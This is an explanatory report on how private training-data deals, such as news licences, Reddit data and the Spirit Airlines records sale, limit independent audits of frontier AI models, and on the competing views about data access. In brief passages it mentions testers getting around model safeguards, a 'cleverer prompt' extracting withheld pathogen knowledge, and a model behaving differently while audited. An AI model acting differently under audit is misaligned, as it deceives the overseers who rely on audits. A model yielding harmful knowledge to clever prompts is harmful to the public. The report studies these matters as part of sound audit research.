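# How private training-data deals affect independent audits of frontier AI models

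## How frontier models are trained and what independent auditors check

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its developer trains it by running enormous amounts of text, images and other material through a neural network, while an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numerical strengths of its connections) to improve the output. The model's knowledge and a good part of its behavior come from this material. Much of it is public, but some comes from private data deals, which are contracts or user terms that supply training data the public cannot obtain.

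An independent audit is a check of a model, or of a developer's claims about it, by people the developer does not control. Auditors may want to know whether a high test score is genuine, or whether the model contains copies of someone's private text. Seeing the training data would often help them, but they seldom can. How much this limits an audit depends on what the auditors are checking, which stage of training used the data, and what else the developer lets them see.

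### The stages of training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes development as a sequence that starts with data curation, in which developers and data workers collect raw material, remove duplicates and filter out harmful content. Developers next pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns general patterns of language and fact. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model". Developers then refine the base model in post-training, for instance into an assistant that follows instructions.

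Developers of closed models do not publish how much of each kind of data they use in each training stage. The Allen Institute for AI does so for Olmo 3, an open-data model whose training data it released along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), drawn largely from crawled web sources and academic PDFs. The team then ran a shorter phase, called mid-training, on 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the earlier volume, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. They deliberately included instructions and worked-out reasoning in this phase to prepare the model for later stages. A final phase of training on long documents taught the model to handle long inputs.

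Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, and more of it is created specifically for training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, each attempt is scored, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check of the answer, as in mathematics or programming.

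Reinforcement learning increasingly takes place in purpose-built environments. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, define an environment by the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task adds a prompt and a grader. In one of their examples, the prompt is to make a pivot table of revenue by region, the model attempts this in a clone of Excel, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Developers who buy such material are buying mostly software and instructions, and the model learns largely from text it generates itself. Developers also reuse successful attempts as examples in mid-training, and suppliers told Barber and Denain that they do not always know how customers use what they sell.

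Private material can enter at any of these points. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text from sources that include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), the company's own web crawler, private third-party datasets, users' interactions with its products, synthetic data, and examples of office work commissioned from professionals. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, also covers licensed datasets, physical texts that the company acquired, and prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning. Both companies sort their data by source and hardly at all by training stage, so a reader cannot tell whether a particular kind of private archive was used as pre-training text or to create graded tasks.

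### Four audit tasks

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. A contaminated score partly reflects recall rather than ability, which can mislead research as well as marketing. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download but whose earlier training data is secret. When the mid-training data contained the test, rewarding a model's answers regardless of whether they were right could raise its score as much as rewarding correct answers. A researcher unaware of the overlap would have attributed the improvement to reinforcement learning.

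Memorization is the storage of specific training text in a model's weights in a recoverable form, and extraction is getting the model to output that text. An auditor might type the first two sentences of a news story and see whether the model supplies the next three paragraphs word for word. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that this kind of test produces both false negatives and false positives. A model can store a text without reproducing it, and deliberate extraction fails for part of the training data. They also cite work in which models produced passages verbatim that were not in the training data.

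If a model does not reproduce a text, auditors can still use membership inference, which means judging from the model's behaviour whether the text was in its training data. In the formal definition given in *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the auditor computes a score s(x; M) for a candidate text x and a model M, and predicts "member" if the score reaches a threshold λ. Most scores are based on how well the model predicts the text, on the assumption that it predicts familiar wording better. Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods on models whose training data is public, so they could check the predictions. The best method reached an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that a random training text outscores a random outside text about two times in three, which gives auditors some evidence about a large collection of texts but only weak evidence about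 any one document.

The third task is tracing a behaviour to the data behind it. If Olmo 3 kept inserting the same odd step into its solutions to geometry problems, an auditor could search its published training sets for that step and read the documents that contain it. A match would show that the model could have learned the step from those documents. Establishing whether they caused the behaviour is harder and may require further training runs with the documents removed.

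Replication can mean repeating an evaluation, which requires continued access to the same model version after newer ones replace it, or repeating a training result, which requires the data and the recipe. For *WildTrace* (2026), a test of methods for detecting training data, researchers ran their own supervised fine-tuning on the Olmo 3 base model with 7 billion weights, making two passes over the published instruction dataset. They started preference tuning and reinforcement learning from later published versions. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release, with model versions, data mixtures and training code for every major stage, so that others can reproduce and audit the work. Replication can be expensive even when the data is published. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75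 million at market rates, and that model is small compared with frontier models.

### Access to the model and access to the data

An auditor with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access includes the weights and the internal activations, which are the values the network computes as it runs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places a grey-box level between the two, where the auditor gets partial information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Membership inference usually needs those probabilities. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) adds a "de facto" white-box level, where the auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy it.

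None of these levels includes the training data. Weights are numbers with no index of the documents that shaped them, so a researcher can have every weight of an open-weight model and still not know what its developer trained it on. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat training data separately, under information about the model. Only their tier with the most access lets an evaluator query the datasets, under the developer's control.

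Shen and colleagues distinguish two levels of description for the data and three levels of access to it, and identify the goals for which each level is the minimum needed.

| Level | What the developer provides | A goal for which it is the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the data: size, types of source, use of synthetic, personal or copyrighted material, filtering | Assurance that the developer kept test questions out of training |
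| 1b. Supply-chain information | An account of how the data was obtained: collection, consent, licences, vendors, workers | Assurance that the developer complied with licences |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no to the question whether a given document is in the data | Checking for particular test questions, or for one person's data |
| 2b. Subset access | A sample or a part of the data | Judging how representative the data is, if the sample is large and random |
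| 2c. Full data access | The whole dataset for one or more parts of development | The same judgement, without relying on a sample |

Full data access covers dataset information, membership and samples, but it does not automatically include supply-chain information, because consent forms and contracts are not part of the training text. At level 1a, an auditor has only the developer's word, and Shen and colleagues note that even a yes-or-no answer at level 2a can be verified only against the actual data. Omissions are the hardest to catch, because an auditor who does not know which document to ask about has little chance of finding that the developer left it out.

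### Who the outsiders are

Public researchers work with what anyone can buy or download. For closed models, that means black-box access through a product, sometimes with a few token probabilities, and published descriptions of the training data. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish one such description, the training-content summary. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents above are examples.

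Auditors under contract with a developer see more of the model. They may test it before release, or try a version without its safeguards, as outside testers did for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. They don't necessarily see more of the training data, and the contract gives the developer a say in what they see. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that external evaluators often had only black-box access, days rather than weeks for testing, and limited information that they frequently could not verify. Two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

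Regulators and courts can sometimes compel disclosure, which neither of the other groups can do. Tlaie and Farrell cite the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent from another field. It mandates audits of very large online platforms, with access to source code and all relevant data. EU reviews of high-risk medical devices often cover training data too. Such legal powers can give an authority access to the full dataset, but that helps only if the authority has the staff and tools to search it.

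### What each level reveals about one newspaper article

The editor of a regional newspaper might want to know whether a developer trained a frontier model on a thousand-word article published on the paper's website in 2024. With only black-box access, she can prompt the model with the article's opening lines. She has good grounds for suspicion if the model continues the article word for word, though the text may have come from a copy on another site. She learns very little if the model continues it differently.

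From dataset information (1a), she can learn whether articles like hers were eligible. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists Common Crawl and general-interest web content that the company's crawler collected up to May 2026, so a freely readable article from 2024 could well be in the data. It would make up roughly one part in eight billion of a 10-trillion-token corpus, far too little to noticeably change any summary statistic. A more detailed description would help her more. Common Crawl publishes its archive in dated versions, and anyone who knows the version can look up a page. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most providers name the archive without the version, and that no provider names the specific websites it crawled.

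Supply-chain information (1b) covers how the developer obtained the text. The editor could learn from a complete account whether the developer crawled her site, licensed the newspaper's archive or bought the text from an intermediary. The published summaries give far less detail. Anthropic answers "Yes" to the question about commercial licences but names no licensor. OpenAI mentions partnerships that may include access to archives but doesn't name the partners. Even if a developer named her newspaper as a licensor, the editor still wouldn't know whether this article passed the developer's filters.

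Membership access (2a) gives a direct answer to the editor's question, as long as she and the developer agree on what counts as the article. If a news agency distributed a shortened version, a search for her exact text could return "no" even though most of her sentences are in the data under another headline. Shen and colleagues therefore allow for looser searches, by phrase or by approximate match. A "yes" alone also doesn't show how many copies are in the data or at which stage of training they were added.

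Subset access (2b) is poorly suited to checking whether the training data contains a particular document. A random 1% sample of the data has a 1% chance of containing an article that occurs once. If 50 copies are scattered through the corpus, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 40%. Finding the article proves that it is in the data, but failing to find it is very weak evidence that it is absent. The same sample would be enough to estimate what share of the data is news.

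With full data access (2c), the editor's expert can count every copy and near-copy of the article, see which training stages used them, and look for derived material, such as a question-and-answer exercise written from the article for post-training. He still needs the contracts to find out whether the newspaper agreed to the use, and tests on the model itself to find out how much of the article it retained.

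## What private data deals contain and how often they are exclusive

An exclusive licence bars the data's owner from supplying the same data to others, or to a named class of others. Few documented deals include one, so a newspaper that licenses its articles to an AI company probably keeps the right to sell the same archive to other AI companies. Auditors still seldom have a copy of what a developer bought. Confidentiality, price and privacy prevent them from getting one more often than exclusivity does, and some of the material never circulated outside the company that sold it.

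### Publishers' archives and platform content

In May 2024 News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times*, agreed to supply OpenAI with current and archived articles from its main news titles. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) puts the price at more than $250 million over five years, including credits for OpenAI's services. Its table of 24 deals also lists payments of at least $16 million a year from OpenAI to the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, and $20–25 million a year from Amazon to the *New York Times*. Other news publishers get much less. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) cites estimates of about $5 million a year for OpenAI's deal with the publisher of the *Times of India* and $3 million for its deal with the Indian Express Group.

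Academic and book publishers license whole catalogues or single titles. In a 2025 filing, Wiley reported $23 million from licensing scientific content. HarperCollins licensed non-fiction books to Microsoft in 2024 for $5,000 a title, which author and publisher split equally. Open Data Labs' *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*, a longer list from the same research group, adds that the licence runs for three years and that authors must opt in. Neither list contains a deal with a public or university library.

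Platforms sell what their users wrote or uploaded. Google has paid Reddit about $60 million a year since 2024 for users' posts. Shutterstock, which sells stock images and video, made deals worth $25–30 million each with several developers, and the image site Freepik sold about 200 million pictures at two to four cents apiece. AI companies have also bought unpublished footage from video makers for $1–4 a minute. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count only seven deals out of 24 that pay the creators.

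Much of this material is open to any reader or subscriber, so an auditor who wants to test a model on a particular Reddit thread or *Wall Street Journal* article can usually find it. The developer is paying for permission and bulk delivery. Unpublished footage and companies' internal records are not open in this way.

### The trade in company records

In 2026 Forbes reported on AI developers buying the messages and files of failed companies. cielo24, a video-captioning company that was shutting down, sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and Jira tickets (records of tasks and faults) for "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to the extract in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, which also draws on Forbes, reports a lower typical range of $10,000 to $100,000, given by a firm specialising in company closures. It also reports that the firm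 had brought in more than $1 million from almost 100 such data sets, which suggests an average near the bottom of that range.

Spirit Airlines, a US carrier that stopped flying in May 2026, sold a far larger archive. Google won the auction in August with a bid of $10 million, and Mercor came second with $7.5 million, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports estimates of 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, so Google's bid comes to less than two cents a message. According to Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*, the package on offer also included software that Spirit had written and records of flights, maintenance tasks and fares. Such an archive could show a model how a large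 company's staff handle a task across several systems.

A contractor must strip out personal data before Google receives anything. *Spirit Airlines data* (Constantin, 2026) reports, based on the August sale agreement, that Google could designate the contractor, would pay for the work and could comment on the process. The contractor also had to preserve "referential integrity", meaning that linked records stay linked. For instance, if a code replaces a mechanic's name in the maintenance log, the same code has to replace it in the emails. This makes the data more useful for training but also makes the mechanic easier to identify.

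The flight attendants' union objected to the sale, and 121 federal lawmakers criticised it. Google then agreed to exclude health data, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records and identity documents, and to accept a review by an independent assessor chosen together with the union. A judge approved the sale on November 17. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that lawmakers in Washington state have since taken up a bill that would ban the sale of workplace records for AI training, even after de-identification.

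### Commissioned work and user conversations

Some training data is made to order. Mercor, the losing bidder for Spirit's records, recruits specialists to produce examples and feedback for AI developers, and had annualized revenue of about $450 million in 2025. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say the price is usually an hourly rate for the expert plus a charge for coordination and quality control. Developers also buy the reinforcement-learning environments described earlier, but neither list of deals includes one.

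Users receive a free or subsidised service rather than cash for their conversations, and the terms of service give the company rights over what they type. *The great personal data training pipeline* (Wall, 2026) compares three developers' terms as of September 2026. OpenAI may train on individual ChatGPT users' content but by default does not train on business customers' data. Anthropic trains on consumer chats when the user's setting allows it, and exempts business use. Google trains on what it receives through its free developer interface outside Europe, but not through the paid one. Wall was writing for a company that sells a privacy-focused assistant, so he has an interest in the subject, but he quotes or links to the developers' own terms.

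Wall's main example is an employee who pastes her employer's contract into a personal ChatGPT account. OpenAI's terms require her to promise that she has the right to share it, but she probably doesn't. The employer has the original and could test a model for traces of it, but has no reason to unless it learns that she shared the contract.

### How many deals are exclusive

Of the 24 deals they list, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark three as exclusive and 18 as not exclusive. They mark exclusivity as not applicable to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers over unauthorised copies of books. The HarperCollins and Freepik deals have no clear marking.

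Two of the three deals marked exclusive are a stake purchase and a takeover rather than data licences. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, for $14.3 billion, and Salesforce agreed to buy Informatica, a data-management company, for about $8 billion. Owning a stake in a supplier does not alone stop it from selling to others. The non-exclusive group also includes an entry for the LAION and Common Crawl datasets, which are public rather than private deals. Excluding these three entries and the settlement leaves 20 deals, with 17 marked non-exclusive and one marked exclusive.

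It is doubtful that News Corp's deal with OpenAI is exclusive, although it has been labelled that way. OpenAI's announcement, *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), says that OpenAI may display the articles in answers and use them to "enhance its products", but does not call the arrangement exclusive. Tobitt reports that News Corp has since signed a deal worth up to $50 million a year that lets Meta, one of OpenAI's largest competitors, use its content in AI products, even though the five-year OpenAI deal is still running. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that exclusivity commands a higher price and cite News Corp as the example, but OpenAI's payments average about $50 million a year, roughly the same as Meta's maximum. The OpenAI contract could still contain a narrower restriction, such as one on a particular use or for an initial period.

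Other sellers also have more than one buyer. In Open Data Labs' list, the *Financial Times*, Axel Springer and Hearst each have deals with both OpenAI and Microsoft, Reddit has deals with Google and OpenAI, and Shutterstock has deals with seven companies.

There is much less evidence for commissioned work. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark Mercor as non-exclusive and note its reputation as a "Switzerland", a neutral supplier to competing developers. But Mercor could supply competing developers without being allowed to sell the same set of expert answers twice, and a developer that pays for work to its own specification has an obvious reason to forbid resale. Neither list of deals shows whether reinforcement-learning environments can be resold.

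Sales of company records can be exclusive in practice, whatever the contract terms. The trade news site PPC Land found that Google's and Mercor's draft bills of sale for the records of an airline that is winding down were almost identical apart from the price and a clause on moving the files. Mercor's draft was a fallback in case Google's purchase failed, so only one of them could buy the records. The airline is also unlikely to be around in a few years to license its archive again.

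De facto exclusivity is much more common. The contract allows other users, but price, secrecy or technical barriers keep them out. Reddit can sell its data feed to anyone, but a university research group cannot pay $60 million a year for it. Collecting the posts without permission carries legal risk. Reddit is suing the AI search company Perplexity, and Tobitt reports that a judge found it plausible that Perplexity conspired to get around access controls and obtain Reddit's material through third-party scrapers. User conversations are also exclusive in practice, because only the developer has the whole collection, though each user can save and share their own chats.

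### Which clauses keep auditors out

Confidentiality, limits on sharing the data, and deletion terms matter more to auditors than exclusivity, which mainly affects competitors. Few of these contracts are public. Spirit's bankruptcy put an unusually detailed one into court filings, but most publisher deals are known publicly only through short summaries.

An exclusivity clause binds the owner of the data. If the clause covers only other AI developers, the owner can still give an auditor a copy. If it covers everyone, the auditor can't get the data from the owner, but the developer may still be free to show the auditor its own copy.

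**Confidentiality** terms can stop a willing developer from opening its files to an auditor unless the contract makes an exception for audits. Google, for example, must keep the Spirit data confidential, according to Airways. Sometimes the contract itself is also confidential, so an auditor may not even know that the data was sold.

**Limits on sharing the data** vary in strictness. CX Today's *Google’s Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question* reports that, at the time the union objected to the Spirit sale, the agreement let Google transfer the de-identified data to third parties that accepted the same obligations. If that permission survived the November revision, Google could lawfully give the archive to an auditor. The auditor would have to keep it confidential, and so might be unable to publish passages that a model had memorized. A complete ban on transfers would prevent an auditor from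 receiving a copy, but might still allow the auditor to run searches on the developer's own machines.

The Spirit terms also forbid Google from identifying, or trying to identify, people in the data. This protects employees but could hinder a privacy audit. An auditor bound by the same terms might breach them by trying to match a model's output to a particular flight attendant to test whether the de-identification had worked. The agreement includes an independent reviewer who, according to Airways, examines the contractor's assessment of the identification risk before the contractor certifies the data. The review therefore takes place before any training, and the reviewer has no role in testing the finished model.

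**Purpose limits** define what the buyer may do with the material. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe Wiley's licence as limited to a controlled environment. HarperCollins's deal limits how much of a book a model may output word for word, and an auditor can test whether the model stays within that limit. The wording of the permitted purpose determines whether a developer may use licensed text for outside testing. If it mentions only training and product development, a cautious lawyer might conclude that outside testing is not allowed. Competitors lose nothing through such a clause because they have no rights under the contract.

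Deleting training data can permanently prevent an audit of it. Anthropic's settlement with authors requires it to delete data, and the large publisher licences usually grant access for a fixed term, so some may require deletion when they end. Deleting the files does not remove what a trained model has learned from them, but the developer can no longer check whether they included a particular document unless it kept an index or a log. A publisher still has its own archive, but a supplier that has closed may have no copy left.

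### One archive under four arrangements

Suppose the regional newspaper has 10,000 interview transcripts and a developer has trained a model on them. The table shows who could lawfully hold a complete copy for testing the model. It excludes copyright exceptions for research, which differ between countries.

| Arrangement | Who may hold a copy for testing | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public, under an open licence | Anyone | Time and storage |
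| Readable by subscribers, with training licences for many developers | The newspaper, every licensed developer, and anyone else the newspaper permits | The newspaper's permission, perhaps for a fee |
| Readable by subscribers, with a training licence for one developer | The newspaper and that developer, plus an auditor if the exclusivity clause covers only AI developers | The newspaper's permission and a suitably narrow clause |
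| Never published, sold to one developer | The developer, and the newspaper if it kept a copy and the right to use it | The consent of a holder whose contract allows sharing, and protection for the people interviewed |

For an auditor, the second and third arrangements differ little. In both, the newspaper has the transcripts and can test the model itself or have an auditor run the tests in its office. Subscribers can also check individual interviews. An exclusive licence reduces the number of developers with a copy, but developers were unlikely to lend their copies to an auditor anyway.

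Far more changes when the transcripts were never published. Subscribers haven't read them and libraries don't have copies, so nobody outside the newspaper and the developer would recognise a sentence from them in a model's output. If the newspaper then closes, the developer may have the only remaining copy, even if the contract had no exclusivity clause.

### Training rights in newer publisher deals

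Newer publisher deals seem to focus less on training than earlier ones. Rob Kelly, a former content-licensing executive, keeps a log of 99 AI licensing deals, which he discusses in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). By his count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. In September 2026, he estimated that training was the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50% of deals. More deals now cover retrieval, in which a system looks up an article to answer a user's question.

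The decline may be smaller than it looks, because Kelly's two figures don't measure the same thing. A deal can include training without emphasising it. The result also depends on what counts as a deal. Open Data Labs tags 22 of its 2024 entries as retrieval and only three as training, which looks like the opposite of Kelly's account of that year. But 18 of the 22 are individual publishers that signed with Perplexity, and many other entries, including several of OpenAI's large deals, have no tag.

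If the shift is real, auditors have less training text to account for, because an article that a system only looks up does not become part of the model's weights. The shift also complicates black-box tests. When a chatbot with access to News Corp's articles repeats a paragraph word for word, the paragraph may come from the model's weights or from a search. To tell which, an auditor needs to switch retrieval off or test the model without the surrounding product.

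Kelly's log covers content licensing, so it can't show whether developers are buying less private training data overall. The Spirit sale and Mercor's revenue suggest that demand remains strong for records and expert work that publishers can't supply.

### Gaps in the public record

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that most data transactions remain private and that their examples come from announcements, company filings and press reports. They still call the picture "representative", which is hard to justify when the contents of the private deals are unknown. Companies announce partnerships with famous newspapers because both sides benefit from the publicity. They have less reason to disclose that they bought a failed start-up's email or that a contract shuts out a competitor. Exclusive deals could therefore be more common than the table shows, particularly for commissioned data.

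Some sellers disclose a deal without naming the buyer. Oxford University Press confirmed only that it was working with companies that develop language models. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, told investors about a third such customer but did not name it.

Some of the published details are also unreliable. Open Data Labs gives "$450M ARR" (annual recurring revenue) as the price of both the *Financial Times*'s deal with OpenAI and Taylor & Francis's deal with Microsoft. The figure matches Mercor's, so it was almost certainly entered in the wrong rows. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put the Taylor & Francis deal at about $10 million. They also say Wiley's $23 million came from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Perplexity together, while the longer list attributes it to a single undisclosed buyer.

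Internal company records are the least visible part of the market. The closure firm in heise online's report had sold almost 100 data sets, about as many as there are deals in Kelly's log.

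## Four views on whether auditors need the training data

A developer that buys a failed company's email archive has the files and the contract, and usually a duty of confidentiality. People who work on AI audits disagree about how much of this material outsiders need to see. Some want developers to tell the public what is in the data. Others would test the model without examining the data. A third group would let a few vetted auditors examine the data in confidence. A fourth expects paid licences to leave records that scraping does not.

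People who disagree about whether auditors need the training data often have different audits in mind. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book can't get a full answer from the model. A security tester checking whether a model will help someone break into a power station's network may not need the data.

### Tell the public what is in the data

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that while training data stays hidden, rightsholders can't verify whether AI companies respect their preferences, privacy watchdogs can't assess whether a model might have learned from sensitive data, and researchers struggle to understand what goes into large language models. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, and Gahntz leads AI policy at the Mozilla Foundation. They also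 say that developers used to publish more about their data and stopped partly to gain a competitive advantage and partly to avoid liability.

They also argue that disclosure is feasible. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) sets out a framework for grading the training-content summaries that EU law requires, and applies it to five of them. Four passed, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The summary for the Swiss model Apertus earned top marks throughout. Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that since small research teams have produced good summaries, well-funded companies can too. When the paper was written in March 2026, none of the leading developers had published a summary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since done so.

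The comparison with small teams is not entirely fair, because a team that already publishes its data reveals nothing new by describing it, while a company with dozens of confidential licences may need its licensors' consent to name them. The teams behind open-data models such as Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE avoid this problem by training on data they can release. They publish much more than a summary, and the Instella-MoE team gives auditing as one of its reasons.

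Supporters of California's AB 2013 also argue for disclosure. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, and xAI, the developer of Grok, is challenging it in court. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises a brief by several prominent researchers and two organisations, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). They argue that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its data, and that undisclosed data can hide contaminated benchmarks, personal information and illegal material. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes developers' control over this information as a monopoly that transparency laws can disrupt.

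In its best example, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has removed it. Suppose a tester asks a model how to make a pathogen more contagious and the model refuses. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but have learned in post-training to withhold it, in which case a cleverer prompt might get the answer. The tester can try many prompts, but searching the training data would more directly address whether the model has the knowledge.

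A public summary of the training data would not settle the question, however. A developer could truthfully write that it had filtered out hazardous biology papers, and readers would still not know how many got through. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for this kind of mismatch between a law's goal and the disclosure it requires. They also doubt that anyone would catch inaccurate summaries, which they compare with nutrition labels on food. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later abandoned such sampling. Training-data summaries would be harder to check than nutrition labels, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in food, but nobody can verify most statements about a training set without access to the data.

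Some disclosure proposals may also require information that developers don't have. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), by Joe Mullin, criticises a separate California bill that would require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Mullin writes that this information often does not exist and cannot realistically be obtained. Copyright arises as soon as someone creates a work, so a web crawl collects text from countless owners who aren't listed in any register. This objection applies much less to disclosing private data deals, because a developer that pays for an archive knows who sold it.

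### Test the model and keep the data confidential

The technical case for testing models is that training data only partly determines how they behave. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that behaviour also depends on a model's architecture, learning algorithm and training settings, so two models trained on identical data can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Auditors often cannot establish how a model behaves by studying its data alone, but they can observe its behaviour directly if they can send it inputs. The paper concludes that almost every informative audit requires at least this black-box access.

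Suppose two developers train hiring tools on the same set of CVs, of which only 5% come from women. One developer gives those CVs extra weight during training to offset the imbalance, and the other does nothing. An auditor who reads only the CVs will reach the same verdict on both tools, but one who submits matched applications from men and women can find out whether either tool discriminates. Shen and colleagues argue more generally that representative data is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model.

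*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues against audits that examine only the data, but it still gives data inspection a role. For example, inspection can help auditors find groups that the data underrepresents and can encourage developers to acquire and clean their data responsibly.

Developers add a commercial argument. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in its case against AB 2013, claims that the company's dataset sources, dataset sizes and data-cleaning methods are trade secrets. Under California law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. xAI argues that models are only as good as their data, so developers spend heavily on finding good sources that competitors have missed. It says that if it published this information, competitors would immediately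 acquire the sources they lacked, use the dataset sizes to find gaps in their own data, and learn from the cleaning methods which material xAI considers most useful. It also argues that consumers care far more about a model's performance than about technical details of its training.

The secret can be a developer's choice of public sources. In one of xAI's examples, many developers collect legal texts from court websites, but some may also use Justia, a legal information site, or the US Government Publishing Office. Anyone can visit both, but knowing that a developer found them worth using is valuable.

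The same reasoning helps explain why confidentiality is so important in non-exclusive data deals. A competitor that learns about the source can't buy the data if the developer has an exclusive licence, but otherwise it can approach the same seller, so the developer's main protection is secrecy. Most documented deals are non-exclusive. A ban on exclusive licences might therefore make developers more secretive about their sources, which would not help auditors.

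xAI's argument has some weak points. The company says that dataset information is useful only to parties with the necessary technical expertise, by which it means competitors, but academic researchers and auditors have that expertise too. It also calls datasets the "linchpin" of a model's success. If the data matters that much, information about it should tell an informed reader a good deal about the model.

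More importantly, the argument is about publication. A company doesn't normally lose a trade secret by showing it to someone who has agreed to keep it confidential, and xAI's own engineers work with the data on those terms. xAI even cites court orders that protect AI training data in lawsuits. Such orders typically let the other side's lawyers and experts examine material but forbid them to share it. The trade-secret argument is thus fairly strong against a public list of sources and much weaker against confidential inspection. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the court acknowledged that datasets are important in AI development but found that xAI was unlikely to win on this claim as pleaded.

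Industry guidance also concentrates on testing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes outsiders re-running important evaluations, checking whether tests measure what they are supposed to, and trying to get around a model's safeguards. Replication may require a nearly identical model and the original prompts and scoring rules. The Forum warns that perfect replication may be infeasible when it depends on sensitive intellectual property. But the report covers only assessments of safety-critical capabilities and safeguards. It expressly excludes regulatory compliance and doesn't claim that testing would be enough for a copyright or privacy audit.

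Testing can also give misleading results if the developer or the model behaves differently during the audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compared how much different levels of access helped with three audit tasks. It found that access to a model's internals helped far more with detecting manipulated answers than with estimating unfairness. The study did not vary access to training data, so its results can't show whether that would have helped further.

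Testing a model also cannot show whether people consented to the use of their data, as Shen and colleagues point out. A Spirit flight attendant may object to Google buying her messages even if no Google model ever repeats any of them. To investigate her complaint, an auditor needs the records of the sale and of what the contractor removed.

### Let vetted auditors inspect the data in confidence

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that developers have legitimate secrets but say outside checks are still possible. The paper lists nearly 50 people from universities, research institutes and auditing organisations, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. They argue that the public can't verify a developer's safety claims through transparency alone, because many of the relevant details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose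 that independent auditors examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions.

Other industries already work this way. Investors rely on a financial auditor's opinion without reading the company's ledgers. Before a merger, companies sometimes appoint a "clean team" that examines the other side's confidential records and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI developer could let auditors work at its offices, on monitored computers, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. This would largely address xAI's concern, because competitors would learn only the auditors' conclusions. It could also provide the evidence that a public summary lacks. In CAIDP's weapons example, an auditor could search the filtered data for hazardous papers and report how many remained, without revealing where the rest of the data came from.

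Brundage and colleagues are less clear about training data than about access in general. Their glossary defines white-box access more broadly than usual, to include training data, but their list of things a company might show an auditor mentions only training data summaries. They include direct inspection of the data in the most demanding of their four levels of assurance, which they consider infeasible today. So even the leading proposal for confidential audits doesn't clearly call for data inspection in the audits it recommends for the near future.

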